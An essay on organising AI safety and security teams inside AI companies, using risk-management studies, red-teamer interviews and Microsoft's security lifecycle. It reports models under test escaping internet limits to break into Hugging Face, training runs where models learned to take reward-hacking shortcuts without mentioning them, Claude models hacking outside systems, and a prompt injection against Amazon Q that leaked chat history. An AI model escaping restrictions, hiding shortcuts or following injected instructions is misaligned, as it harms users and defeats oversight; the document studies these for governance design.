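# Where AI safety and security teams should sit inside the companies that build and deploy AI

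## The work, the teams and the possible structures

Companies that develop AI, and companies that build other firms' models into their products, employ specialists to keep those systems from causing harm and to keep attackers out. Their titles include alignment researcher, red-teamer and security engineer. Some work in separate departments, and some sit among the engineers whose products they check. In some companies nobody does this work full time.

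A developer, meaning a company that trains models, has to decide who manages whom among the people who train the models, the people who study how models go wrong and the people who guard the company's systems. A deployer, which builds a model into its products or operations, faces a smaller version of the same problem. The decision affects how early safety and security specialists learn of a danger and whether anyone has to listen when they object. Companies are still changing their reporting lines. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put its safety teams under a vice president for both research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

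### What the specialists do

Seven functions make up most of the work.

- Alignment research: finding out whether a model pursues the aims its developers had in mind, and devising training methods that make it do so. A typical task is to look for cases where a model earns its reward in a way nobody wanted. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the example of a robot that achieves a room free of mess by disabling its own vision, so that it finds none.
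- Dangerous-capability evaluations: measuring whether a model could do severe damage if someone used it for that purpose or if it acted without permission. An evaluator might give a new model a practice computer network and record how far it manages to break in.
- Red teaming: attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. A red-teamer may spend a week writing prompts that lead a chatbot to give instructions it ought to refuse.
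- Safeguards and misuse enforcement: building the filters that block harmful requests, and acting against the customers who keep making them. One day's work might be to tune a filter for malware requests and suspend the accounts behind a burst of them.
- Protection of model weights and infrastructure: weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Engineers here decide, for instance, which employees and which AI agents may read the files that hold the weights.
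- Product security review: checking the software around the model before customers use it. Qi and colleagues cite a demonstration against Amazon's business assistant, Q, in which hidden instructions made the assistant produce a link that sent the user's chat history to an attacker once the user clicked it. A reviewer tries to find such a flaw before launch.
- Risk governance: setting the limits that a model must not pass without further protection, and making sure that the right people see the evidence. Under a rule of Amazon's that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records, the evaluation team must report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

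A small company may give several of these functions to one person. A deployer that uses a model only through the provider's interface does not need to protect model weights, but it still has to review its own product.

### Safety and security

Safety work aims to keep an AI system from causing harm, intended or not, through its own behavior or through misuse. Security work protects systems, data and model weights against people or programs that try to steal, alter or abuse them. Alignment research is safety work, and red teaming can be either safety or security work.

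Researchers disagree on the exact boundary between safety and security. Qi and colleagues distinguish them by what needs protecting, so safety protects the outside world from the system and security protects the system from attackers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, so safety deals with accidental harm and security with deliberate attack. The two definitions classify most problems the same way, but they differ on misuse. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malware, Lin and colleagues' definition makes this a security failure because the harm was intended. Under Qi and colleagues' definition, the broken guardrail is a security failure, but the damage to the malware's victims is a safety problem. A company can use either definition, but it should write down which team handles misuse, since each team could reasonably assume that the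 other does.

The two fields also reason differently about risk, and this matters more than their definitions in deciding where the teams should sit. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident once in a million times. A service that handles ten million requests a day would have about ten such failures daily. A safety team can measure that rate and may accept it if the harm is small enough. But an attacker who discovers what triggers the failure can cause it every time. So safety engineers often try to minimize the average loss over the situations they expect, whereas security engineers try to minimize the largest loss an attacker could cause.

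The same test result can then satisfy one team and alarm the other. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, have produced this dispute. Critics of the research point out that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb is naive and impractical, so the danger to the public is slight. Qi and colleagues answer from the security side that the guardrail is a critical property of the system and that breaking it is already a failure, whatever today's model says afterwards. More capable models will also give more practical advice. Both positions are sensible, and a manager choosing between them needs to understand both kinds of reasoning.

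Some evidence suggests that organizations that attend to safety can overlook security. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for managing the safety risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity explicitly, and legislation in 2022 required them to do so. Qi and colleagues, who describe this history, also searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. The word count is weak evidence, but the medical-device case is stronger because a regulator and then a legislature had to act on the gap.

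Some incidents are both safety and security failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats the episode as a failure of the developer's internal controls. It was a safety failure because OpenAI's own models, rather than an outside attacker, behaved in a way the company had tried to prevent. But the control that failed at OpenAI was a security control, and Hugging Face suffered a break-in. The paper recommends that outside evaluators examine how such companies monitor AI agents, what permissions and restrictions they place on those agents, and how well aligned their models are. Alignment researchers and security engineers would need each other to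 do all of that. If their reporting lines meet only at the chief executive, someone has to arrange their cooperation during an emergency.

### Four structures

A company can arrange this work in four basic ways. In a separate structure, a specialist team with its own management reviews the work of the product teams or advises them. In an embedded structure, specialists work every day inside a product team. In a dispersed structure, the product teams share the work, and no central group is responsible for all of it. A hybrid structure combines a central specialist group with embedded specialists or with champions, who are product team members with part-time safety or security duties.

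The table shows a simplified version of one evaluator's job under each structure. The evaluator tests whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks.

| Structure | The evaluator's day | Manager | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Receives a nearly finished model, tests it among other evaluators and sends the training team a report | Head of evaluations | Depends on the quality of the tests and findings |
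| Embedded | Sits with the training team, joins its planning meetings and tests unfinished versions as they appear | Head of the training team | Depends largely on what the training team values, including progress toward launch |
| Dispersed | Works as a training engineer and runs the cyberattack tests when the schedule leaves room | Head of the training team | Depends on the training work; the tests may count for little |
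| Hybrid | Spends most of the week with the training team and the rest with other evaluators, agreeing on methods | Head of evaluations, while the head of the training team guides daily priorities | The head of evaluations decides after hearing from the head of the training team |

The evaluator does the same technical task in every row, but the rows differ in how much of the model's development they see and whose good opinion they need.

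Hybrid structures appeal to engineers because they seem to avoid the worst problems of the alternatives. In *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (2026), a case study of companies that write software for physical devices, practitioners discussing how to introduce AI agents into their work worried that a central team would lose touch with everyday engineering and leave everyone dependent on a few experts. They preferred central standards, with "AI ambassadors" in the local teams to spread knowledge and keep experiments in line with company strategy. The study covered AI adoption rather than safety and reports what practitioners wanted, so it is at best a hint about what would work for safety teams.

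### Solid and dotted lines

The evaluator in the hybrid structure has two bosses. Organization charts use a solid line for the manager who sets the evaluator's pay and promotion, and a dotted line for the one who only guides the work.

Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, surveyed technical staff in ten organizations, including government laboratories, aerospace firms and electronics firms. They analyzed 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members reported both to a project manager, responsible for getting the product out, and to a functional manager, responsible for a technical discipline. In more than half the projects, engineers said the project manager had more influence over the details of their work. In almost 80 percent, they said the functional manager had more influence over salaries and promotions.

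Katz and Allen argued that when the two managers want different things, engineers tend to heed the one who appears to control their pay. The other manager then "exists merely on paper". If the department head alone announces an engineer's raise, the engineer will conclude that only the department head counts, even if the project manager had an equal say in the amount. Their questionnaire did not measure whether engineers side with the manager who seems to control their pay, but the inference is plausible. A company could therefore find out whom an embedded evaluator will side with in a dispute by asking who the evaluator thinks decides their next promotion.

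The same survey found that projects performed best when the two managers had equal influence over work, pay and staffing taken together. It would be rash to apply that result to safety work, because senior managers rated the projects by whether each team met their expectations. An evaluator who delays a launch for good reason might lower a project's rating.

### Three choices under one word

Arguments over whether to "embed" safety staff often treat three choices as one, though a company can make each separately: where a person works, who manages that person, and who makes the decision when the person and the builders disagree. "Embedded" describes where the person works, but it may imply different things about who manages them, depending on who uses the word.

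A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, used "independent" in its strictest sense when it reviewed the Space Shuttle's software. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes an embedded checking team as one that works alongside the developers and reports to the same level of management. The committee thought that such a team could "only barely be thought of as independent", since any independence came from its members' diligence and integrity. If the checkers stayed in the same company but reported to a different level of management, the committee called the arrangement internal verification.

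Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, show that people can take part in developers' work while reporting to different managers. According to Google's *SRE Engagement Model*, these engineers may join a developer team and take part in development, but they belong to a separate organization that parallels the developers' hierarchy. Its incentives also differ, favoring the long-term health of a service over new features. An undated talk on the site of IT Revolution, a publisher on technology management, describes thousands of these engineers reporting to their own vice president, deliberately outside the product organizations.

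Charnock and colleagues use "embedded" more broadly still. Their embedded evaluators work for independent organizations, but typically do so in a developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. So an "embedded" evaluator may report to the builders' own management, to a separate department or to another employer.

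A review team can report to someone outside the group it reviews and still depend on that group for money. The National Research Council committee therefore distinguished managerial independence from financial independence, which requires that someone other than the developers control the reviewers' budget. The committee counted the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center as managerially independent because it reported to the center's director and not to the Shuttle program. But the office got part of its funds for checking software from the Shuttle program.

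Where a team sits and who manages it do not determine who decides in a disagreement. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a separate design question, with possible answers that range from no formal procedure, through a senior employee responsible for safety or the board of directors, to a government body. A right to be heard is also different from stop authority, which is the recognized right to delay or block a training run or launch until a named person or body overrules it. Amazon's reporting rule is useful because it ensures that three senior officers hear of a dangerous result, but it does not by itself give the evaluators power to hold the model back.

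Two evaluators might both find that a model is better at cyberattacks than its developer expected. One sits among the training engineers, reports to a head of evaluations outside the training organization, and can halt the launch until the chief executive makes a decision. The other works in a separate building, reports to the executive in charge of training, and can only advise. The first is in a stronger position to delay the launch, even though the second looks more independent on a floor plan.

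## Deciding which tasks need closeness to builders and which need distance

A single department often does some work that needs closeness to the builders and some that needs distance from them. The people who build a filter against malware requests have to know the model well and talk to its trainers every day. Someone also has to decide whether the filter is good enough for the model to launch, and a person whose bonus depends on the launch should not make that decision alone. A company that draws its organization chart first will probably put both jobs in a "safeguards" team under one manager. It does better to list the tasks and sort them by whether they need closeness or distance before drawing the chart.

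### Five questions about each task

The list of tasks should name actions, such as "choose the test questions" or "suspend an abusive account", because "safety" and "red teaming" are too broad to sort. The company can then ask five questions about each action.

1. Does the task need daily knowledge of the training run? Some faults are visible only to a person who knows how the trainers calculated the reward or what data they added last week.
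2. Does it judge the builders' own work? Few people grade their own manager's project harshly.
3. Can the result delay revenue? If it can, the specialist will come under pressure, and the findings need a route to someone senior who is not responsible for the launch date.
4. Does it need secrecy from colleagues? Trainers who have seen the questions in a test may train toward them, even without meaning to. And nobody can investigate an employee suspected of copying weights from a desk in that employee's team.
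5. Does the company gain from doing it once for everyone? Ten product teams do not need ten ways of measuring whether a model can write malware.

The answers affect different decisions. A need for daily knowledge affects where a person works. If the task involves judging the builders or can delay revenue, that affects who should manage the person and set their pay. A need for secrecy affects who may read which files. Work that is best done once belongs in a central group, though that group may exist only to save labor and need not check on anybody. Placing a task by its number of yeses would therefore be a mistake, since one person can sit with the trainers and report to a manager elsewhere.

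The table applies the questions to the seven functions at a typical developer.

| Function | Daily knowledge of training? | Judges the builders? | Can delay revenue? | Secret from colleagues? | Best done once? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Seldom | Partly | Beside the trainers; someone else judges the results |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, the test questions | Yes | Separate management, with access to the trainers |
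| Red teaming | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, the attack plans | Partly | Early contact with the builders; fresh attackers later |
| Safeguards and misuse enforcement | Yes, for filters | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, for enforcement | Filters near the builders; enforcement central |
| Protection of weights and infrastructure | Partly | Seldom | Sometimes | Yes, for investigations | Yes | Central |
| Product security review | No, but of the product | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Partly | Central standards; reviewers who know the product |
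| Risk governance | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Outside the building teams |

These are starting points, and a company may reasonably depart from some of them. A deployer that uses a model through the provider's interface has no training run to know about. It needs the equivalent knowledge of its own product: the instructions it gives the model, the data the model can read and the actions the model can take.

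### A fault inside the training pipeline

Closeness to builders matters most when the problem arises in training itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. This discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, but a model can stop mentioning them and still take them.

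Roughly this happened in a small training run that did not form part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of words related to shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

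An evaluator who received only the finished model would have seen fewer references to shortcuts in its reasoning, and might well have reported an improvement. Finding the fault required knowing which text the reward calculation had access to, and people usually learn that by working on the training code.

But working close to the code does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same kind of accident at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). The accident affected about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and was at least the second independent incident at the company. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, blames poor processes. A developer therefore needs to explicitly assign someone to check the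 pipeline, as well as seat that person near the builders.

OpenAI found that it had made a similar mistake in some of its training runs and published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis, a judgment reached after discussions with OpenAI staff. This is a sensible division of work. Insiders are best placed to trace and repair such a fault, but they have an interest in concluding that it did little damage, so it helps to have an outsider check that conclusion.

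### Tasks that pull both ways

Dangerous-capability evaluations need a similar division. Evaluators have to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, because a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The model's trainers know best which prompts and tools bring out its full ability, but they should not choose the test questions or decide what the score means. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on elicitation and independent external testing for both cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. A company can have the trainers help with elicitation while the evaluators keep the questions from them and write the conclusion.

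Alignment research divides differently, between devising a training method and testing it. The researcher who devises a method should work with the people who will use it, because a method that does not fit the training run is of little use. Someone else should test whether the method worked, because the researcher who devised it naturally hopes that it did.

People who build safeguards need to work closely with the model's developers, because a filter has to suit the model it protects. Enforcement works better in a central group, because a customer banned by one product team can otherwise move to another product. Banning a customer who pays well also loses the company money, which is a reason to keep the decision away from the sales staff. Security engineers who protect model weights have to learn how researchers use the files, or they will write rules that people work around. But they need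 to keep any investigation of an insider secret from the suspect's colleagues.

Some tasks need both closeness and distance. Whoever investigates a serious incident needs access to the logs, the code and the people involved, but also has to judge those people's work. The company can give this access to an investigator who reports to a manager outside the team that built the system, or even one who works for another organization. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic plans to bring in METR, the outside evaluator that had already attacked its monitoring system, to review incidents in which Claude models began hacking outside systems during evaluations. Large companies apply a related principle in the three lines model, which separates operating managers, risk specialists and internal auditors.

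### How fast the risk changes

How close a specialist should be also depends on how fast a danger develops. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, made this point about strategy risks, drawing on ten years of research in companies. A company accepts these risks on purpose to earn a return, as a bank does when it lends money. Kaplan and Mikes put bribery and rogue trading in a separate category of preventable risks, which a company gains nothing by taking, and recommended rules, internal controls and audits for them. AI companies have both kinds. An employee stealing model weights is a preventable risk, and strict access rules suit it. Training a more capable model is a strategy risk, and nobody can write rules in advance for everything the model might do.

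For strategy risks Kaplan and Mikes described three arrangements, each with a company that used it.

Independent experts suit long technical projects whose dangers change slowly. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the part of NASA that builds robotic spacecraft, a board of independent specialists challenges each project's designs and risk estimates. The board needs to meet only once or twice a year, although its head sees the project leader every quarter. The meetings are rough, and one member described the board as "throwing stones". The board also controls reserves of money and time. A simple extension of an earlier mission needs a financial reserve of 10 to 20 percent, whereas a component that has never worked even on Earth may need 50 to 75 percent. JPL has deferred or canceled projects that could not cover the reserve.

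Facilitators suit stable businesses in which risks build up from many small decisions in different departments, so no single staff group knows enough to assess them all. The chief risk officer of Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, ran dozens of workshops a year. Employees anonymously scored each risk from 1 to 5 on its impact, its likelihood and the strength of existing controls. They then discussed the rankings and named an owner for each major risk. The company used the results to allocate its capital budget, which gave managers a reason to report risks they might otherwise have hidden.

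Embedded experts suit businesses in which one decision can change the overall risk in a day. JP Morgan Private Bank adopted this arrangement in 2007. Its risk managers worked beside the portfolio managers and reported both to the business's executives and to an independent central risk function. One risk manager said that a portfolio manager might bring him three trades that all added to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten, he said, the manager had not intended this, and the two would redesign the trades together, which a board that met twice a year could not have done.

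Kaplan and Mikes warned that embedded experts may "go native", becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners". This is a form of capture, in which reviewers gradually adopt the goals and assumptions of the people they review. Capture has also been a problem in aircraft certification. Kaplan and Mikes made the senior risk officer and ultimately the chief executive responsible for preventing it, but did not explain how either would notice it.

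A large company can combine the arrangements. At Infosys, an Indian technology services company, a central team set risk policy, while specialized teams worked with the local businesses and referred only exceptions to the central team. For example, a specialized team could refer a case in which a client manager wanted to give a risky customer longer to pay.

By this reasoning, a developer should keep the people who watch a training run close to it, since a model's behavior can change during the run. An independent board that meets a few times a year could still review slower matters, such as the limits that no model may pass without further protection. But many companies will find that a risk they had treated as slow has sped up, and they should then sort the tasks again.

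Kaplan and Mikes support the three arrangements with company cases they chose themselves, and they did not compare losses or accidents across companies with different arrangements. They praised JPMorgan Chase, the private bank's parent, for its strong risk management in the financial crisis. After the issue went to press, JPMorgan revealed significant trading losses at one of its units, and the editors of Harvard Business Review added a note saying so. The article is more useful for its reasoning about speed and knowledge than as proof that any of these structures works.

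### What red-teamers report about closeness and distance

Red teaming is the hardest task in the table to place, because testers can be too far from builders or too close to them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports both problems, based on interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI systems or did closely related work. The first two interviews served partly to refine the questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming companies and two worked on government projects.

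Red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants said it happened after the developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release. By then, fixing a serious problem was expensive and could mean missing a deadline. One tester of an app for trying on clothes and makeup recalled a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

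Some managers even discouraged testers from succeeding. An outsourced red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester said his team entered weather-prediction software through a backdoor and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The leadership was at first amused by the resulting false disaster reports and thought they might serve as publicity, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

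Both men worked for outside firms, so on an organization chart they were about as far from the builders as testers can be. That distance did not protect them, presumably because their firms depended on the clients whose systems they attacked. The National Research Council committee's distinction between managerial and financial independence applies here. An outside tester whose next contract depends on a favorable result may have less freedom than an employee with a secure job and a manager in another department.

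The testers were also often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to testers who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. A central group could arrange that support once for everyone, but small red teams spread across products are unlikely to be able to arrange their own.

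Red-teamers who worked closely with the people who trained the model had the opposite problem, too much familiarity. A university researcher said these testers know how the developers trained the model and look for faults along those lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". In several organizations the same people both attacked the system and proposed the repairs, which would make this familiarity hard to avoid. Ren and colleagues also cite an expert on a government project whose manager told testers to use their imaginations, since the engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. That instruction leaves known attacks untested, but this seems to be a different problem from familiarity, since a manager could give a distant team the same instruction.

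Distance from builders also would not have fixed the narrow assignments that some participants described. A four-person team at a social media company divided up a list of keywords, and each member checked whether the system produced the words in their share. An engineer at an e-commerce company said its safety work aimed to make it the second-least compliant company in the industry, so that it would escape regulators' attention.

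The study is a limited guide to where teams should sit. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' contacts, so some may have shared experiences and complaints. More than half had done red teaming for less than a year, and their average age was 26. The claim that closeness makes testers predictable depends mainly on the university researcher's account. Nobody counted how many flaws close and distant teams found. Companies outside China may also treat their testers differently. The interviews show that these pressures occur, but not how common they are.

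The complaints that testing comes too late and that it is too predictable are compatible, because the first is about timing and the second is about what the testers know. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are still easy to make, and suggest bringing in people from outside the organization for fresh ideas. A company could put one experienced red-teamer in the early design meetings and later have attackers who have not seen the defenses test the result. One company in the study already combined its professional testers with users recruited for their aggressiveness. Rotation would also help. After a year with one training team, a red-teamer could move on to attack another team's model.

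Early testing will still achieve little if the launch schedule leaves no time for repairs. A developer could adapt JPL's reserves by setting aside time before each launch in proportion to how new the model is, and letting someone outside the training team decide how much. Fixing a serious problem would then use time already in the plan, and testers would have less reason to expect an angry call from leadership.

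## How software companies made security part of engineering

Software companies struggled with late testing long before AI companies did. During the 2000s, Microsoft moved much of its security work into the development process, and its engineers described how they did it.

### From an email to a process

In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent an email about "Trustworthy Computing" that challenged the company to make its code more secure and reliable, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. ESJ's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that most of Microsoft's developers soon took a month-long course in secure programming, during which development of the forthcoming Windows Server 2003 almost stopped.

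Product teams then held what Microsoft called security pushes, in which they reviewed their code and attacked their own software. Lipner and Howard (2005), who both worked on security at Microsoft, admit in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the timing was an accident. Windows Server 2003 was already in final testing when the decision came, so the teams had to rush work that they should have spread over the whole project. This disrupted plans and schedules, and Lipner and Howard thought the pushes would have been much harder without active support from top management.

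A single pause needs little more than an executive with the power to order it, but to repeat the work on every product, Microsoft needed a permanent group and a rule. It had set up the group, a central security team called the Secure Windows Initiative, well before 2002. That team organized the Windows push and later reviewed the product before release. The rule came about two years after the email, when senior leaders authorized the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each stage of development.

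By 2005 the SDL was becoming mandatory for any software that would handle personal information, connect to a network or run inside an organization. Few products were exempt; Lipner and Howard's example is a series of games for very young children.

### The steps and who did them

The SDL divided the work between the product team, which built the software, and the central security team.

| Stage | Product team | Central security team |
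|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Sets security goals and asks for an adviser | Assigns the adviser and plans its own staffing |
| Design | Models threats and limits the features open to attack | Reviews plans and answers questions |
| Implementation | Follows coding standards, reviews code and runs testing tools | Trains engineers and supplies expertise |
| Verification | Holds a security push on the nearly finished product, including old code | Advises the team |
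| Release | Answers a questionnaire and supplies information | Conducts the final security review |
| After release | Fixes reported flaws | Investigates their root causes |

The adviser, whom Microsoft's staff called the "security buddy", belonged to the central team but stayed with one product from planning to release. They told the product's managers which security requirements the product would have to meet, and warned them if the work was falling behind. This let the central team see the product while its design could still change, and gave the product team one person to ask.

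Microsoft's security advisers were supposed to help product teams solve their own problems rather than solve the problems for them. The company deliberately kept the central security team small compared with its engineering workforce, so product teams had to remain responsible for the security of what they built. In this hybrid structure, the security specialists had their own management, but the product teams did most of the security work.

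Threat modeling shows why the people building a product had to take part in securing it. The team goes through the product one component at a time, listing the assets each component manages, such as stored passwords, and the interfaces through which someone could reach them. It then identifies what could harm each asset, estimates how likely that is, and chooses countermeasures, such as encrypting the passwords. Testers use the results to decide what to test most thoroughly. An outsider would struggle to model the threats well because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of the people who designed the component.

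Lipner and Howard report that the central team considered threat modeling the most important part of the SDL, though it had not measured this. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing* gives a persuasive reason for this view: many vulnerabilities come from a product's design, and a team that looks only for coding mistakes will miss them. For example, a program with no coding errors can still let strangers use a function meant for administrators.

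The final security review took place two to six months before the software was complete, when the product team was supposed to have almost finished making other changes. The central team's reviewers checked whether the product could withstand attacks that had recently worked on similar software. They also reexamined bugs that were first reported as security problems but that the product team later judged harmless. This was a good use of limited time, since a team in a hurry to release has a reason to decide that a bug is harmless.

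For a major product, the review included a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in as an attacker would. Lipner and Howard did not think such tests made software secure. They wrote that if a test revealed many flaws, the earlier stages had failed, and the team should redo those stages instead of repairing only the flaws found.

A company can require a security review without giving the reviewers authority to stop a release. Lipner and Howard describe the final review as more than a pass/fail exercise, because it gave the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack. The review could still change the product, as it did with Windows Server 2003, where it significantly affected the default settings.

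### What the vulnerability counts can show

Microsoft judged its results mainly by security bulletins, its public notices of fixed flaws. Lipner and Howard compared the critical and important bulletins issued in the first year after release for Windows 2000, built without the SDL, and Windows Server 2003, built with most of it. eWeek reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 percent. Howard put the fall at 63 percent in a company interview, but he was counting vulnerabilities, and one bulletin can cover several.

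Several other things could have lowered the count. Windows Server 2003 inherited code from earlier versions of Windows that outsiders had been attacking for years, so Microsoft had already fixed many of the flaws that were easiest to find. A bulletin also appears only after somebody discovers a flaw, and discovery depends on how many people use the product and how hard researchers look.

Part of the improvement probably came from switching features off. The web server in Windows Server 2003 needed only one security bulletin in the two years after its release, and that was for a component that was not installed by default. Having fewer active features protects customers and was one of the SDL's aims, but it is different from teaching developers to write code with fewer flaws.

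Critics also objected to the severity ratings. Microsoft had no formal rating system for bulletins when it released Windows 2000, and it later added a fourth level, "important", to the original three. Critics said this made Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 impossible to compare. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had rated the old bulletins again under the newer rules. That was a reasonable way to make the comparison, although Microsoft was rating both products itself and wanted the newer one to do better.

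Lipner and Howard also compared bulletins for two other products, SQL Server and Exchange, before and after a major update that followed a security push. They looked at 24 months on each side of the update for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange. But the products were older in the later periods, so the number of new discoveries might have fallen anyway.

The two men acknowledged that their samples were small and that it was premature to make conclusive claims, though they concluded more confidently that Microsoft's experience indicates the SDL works. A fall of about 60 percent is large, and a month of training and a thorough code review probably contributed to it. But the executive attention, training, threat models and final review all arrived together, so the counts cannot show how much of the fall was due to having a central team or to giving each product an adviser.

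### The central group and its size

Many other companies now have a central software security group. The largest collection of data on them is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a survey that began in 2008. Assessors spend about a month of work on each company, including about 20 interviews, and record which of more than a hundred security activities the company carries out. Weir, Migues and colleagues describe this procedure in *Infiltrating Security into Development*, and two of them were among the assessors.

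The latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organizations with about 223,700 developers and 91,200 applications, according to its publisher, the security company Black Duck (2026). Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), which covered 130 organizations, gives more detailed staffing figures.

| Organizations in the 2023 survey | Median number of full-time security group members per 100 developers |
|---|---|
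| All 130 | 1.38 |
| The 66 with 700 or more developers | 0.69 |
| The 64 with fewer than 700 developers | 2.33 |

The average across all the organizations was 3.87, much higher than the median, because a few had unusually large groups. Without the top ten, it fell to 2.09. The median group had eight or nine people. At the median rate for larger organizations, a company with 1,000 developers would employ about seven specialists, too few to check every change those developers made.

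No two of the 130 organizations arranged their security groups the same way. Some groups belonged to corporate management, some belonged to engineering, and others combined the two. Even in the most dispersed organizations, a central group almost always coordinated the work. Its leader was typically three or four levels below the chief executive. In about half of the organizations, the nearest senior executive was the chief information security officer, who runs security for the whole company.

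Small groups can cover so many developers partly because software now does much of the checking. Companies build and release code through an automated sequence of steps called a delivery pipeline, to which they can add security tests. About 91 percent of the organizations in the 2023 survey had security checkpoints of some kind. Weir and colleagues analyzed 322 assessments made over 12 years and found little consistent growth in developers' security activities until 2015, followed by a strong rise. Over the later period, security professionals also shifted from policing developers toward setting rules and supplying tools that developers use to check their own work.

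BSIMM is a good guide to what security-minded companies do, but it cannot show that a central software security group makes software safer. Weir and colleagues note that a company must have such a group to take part, so the survey has no data on companies without one. It therefore cannot be used to test Black Duck's claim that a company without a group is very unlikely to carry out these activities successfully.

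The companies are also atypical in other ways. The survey's founders set out to interview organizations known for effective security programs, and Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) still describes its participants as having successful ones. A company that tried a central group and gave it up would probably not appear in the survey.

The survey also scores companies by how many activities its assessors observe, not by how many flaws attackers find or how many break-ins follow. A company that runs a dozen activities badly could outscore one that runs six of them well.

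Even within the survey, cause is hard to separate from effect. In 2023, 88 percent of the highest-scoring fifth of companies had security champions on the teams that build their software, compared with 38 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth. Champions may raise the score, or companies may add champions as their programs mature, since older programs tend to have both higher scores and more champions. Black Duck acknowledges that it doesn't have enough data to tell which explanation is right.

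### Does early security work prevent break-ins?

Counts of security failures would be better evidence. Kwon and Johnson, whose work Weir and colleagues summarize, studied 2,386 healthcare organizations and compared security investments made before an incident with those made in response to one. Investing before an incident was associated with lower failure rates and longer intervals before the next breach. This supports starting early, though a well-run hospital may both invest early and avoid breaches for other reasons. The result also doesn't show where the security staff sat.

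Barth and colleagues questioned whether acting early is always better. In their mathematical model of attackers and defenders, a reactive defender could do about as well as a proactive one if it learned from the whole history of attacks and didn't overreact to the latest one. So a company that reacts slowly but studies its failures carefully may be acting reasonably, though this argument is weaker where the first failure could be catastrophic.

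People also disagree about the value of testing late in development. For a study of 25 ways of checking security, Such and colleagues interviewed 14 people and surveyed 115 more. Respondents placed penetration tests, vulnerability scans and architecture reviews among the most cost-effective. Lipner and Howard had thought much less of penetration tests. The two views may be compatible, since a penetration test can be a cost-effective way to find some flaws and still be a poor way to make a product secure.

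None of these studies isolates the effect of putting security checks into a delivery pipeline. The case for doing so depends mostly on the plausible argument that a developer who learns of a flaw within minutes will fix it more cheaply than one who learns of it just before release. That argument applies only to flaws that automated tests can detect.

### A test and a training course that changed little

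Hiring consultants to test a product and train its developers may not give a company the benefits of Microsoft's approach. In *Can Security Become a Routine?*, Poller and colleagues (2017) followed a software development group that tried this. Its members came to understand security better but did not change their routines.

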